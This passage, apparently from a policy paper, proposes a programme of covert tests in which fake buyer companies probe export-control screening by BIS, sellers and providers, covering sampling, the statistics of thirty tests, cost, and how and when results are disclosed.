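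The testers should choose offices, sellers and providers at random, so that the results apply to the whole system. Some test companies should be cheap to set up, and others should have furnished offices, staff and a trading history, with separate results for each kind. The programme should also track what happens to honest new applicants, because an office that refused every small company would stop all the false buyers in the test but turn away honest ones too.

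Thirty tests of the whole process would be enough to distinguish independent checks from checks that rely on each other's results. If the true pass rate for false buyers is 3 per cent, the chance that no more than one of the 30 gets through is 77 per cent. If the rate is 20 per cent, the chance of that is about 1 per cent. Thirty tests cannot prove that a control is excellent, because even if every false buyer is stopped, the true pass rate could be almost 10 per cent. At an assumed $200,000 each, the tests would cost $6 million, about 3 per cent of BIS's 2025 budget.

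The agency should see the results first and have a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, to fix what it can. The testers should then publish how many attempts of each type they made, how many succeeded, and which check stopped each of the others. They should leave out the documents they used and the names of individual officials. A seller that fails once could get a private warning and another test, and be named publicly if it fails again.

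Publishing a high pass rate may encourage some smugglers to try. Keeping it secret would be worse, because smugglers can discover weak sellers by trial and error, while Congress and honest sellers would have no way of knowing the rate. Repeating the tests every year with the same definitions would show whether repairs had worked, provided the testers used new companies each time.
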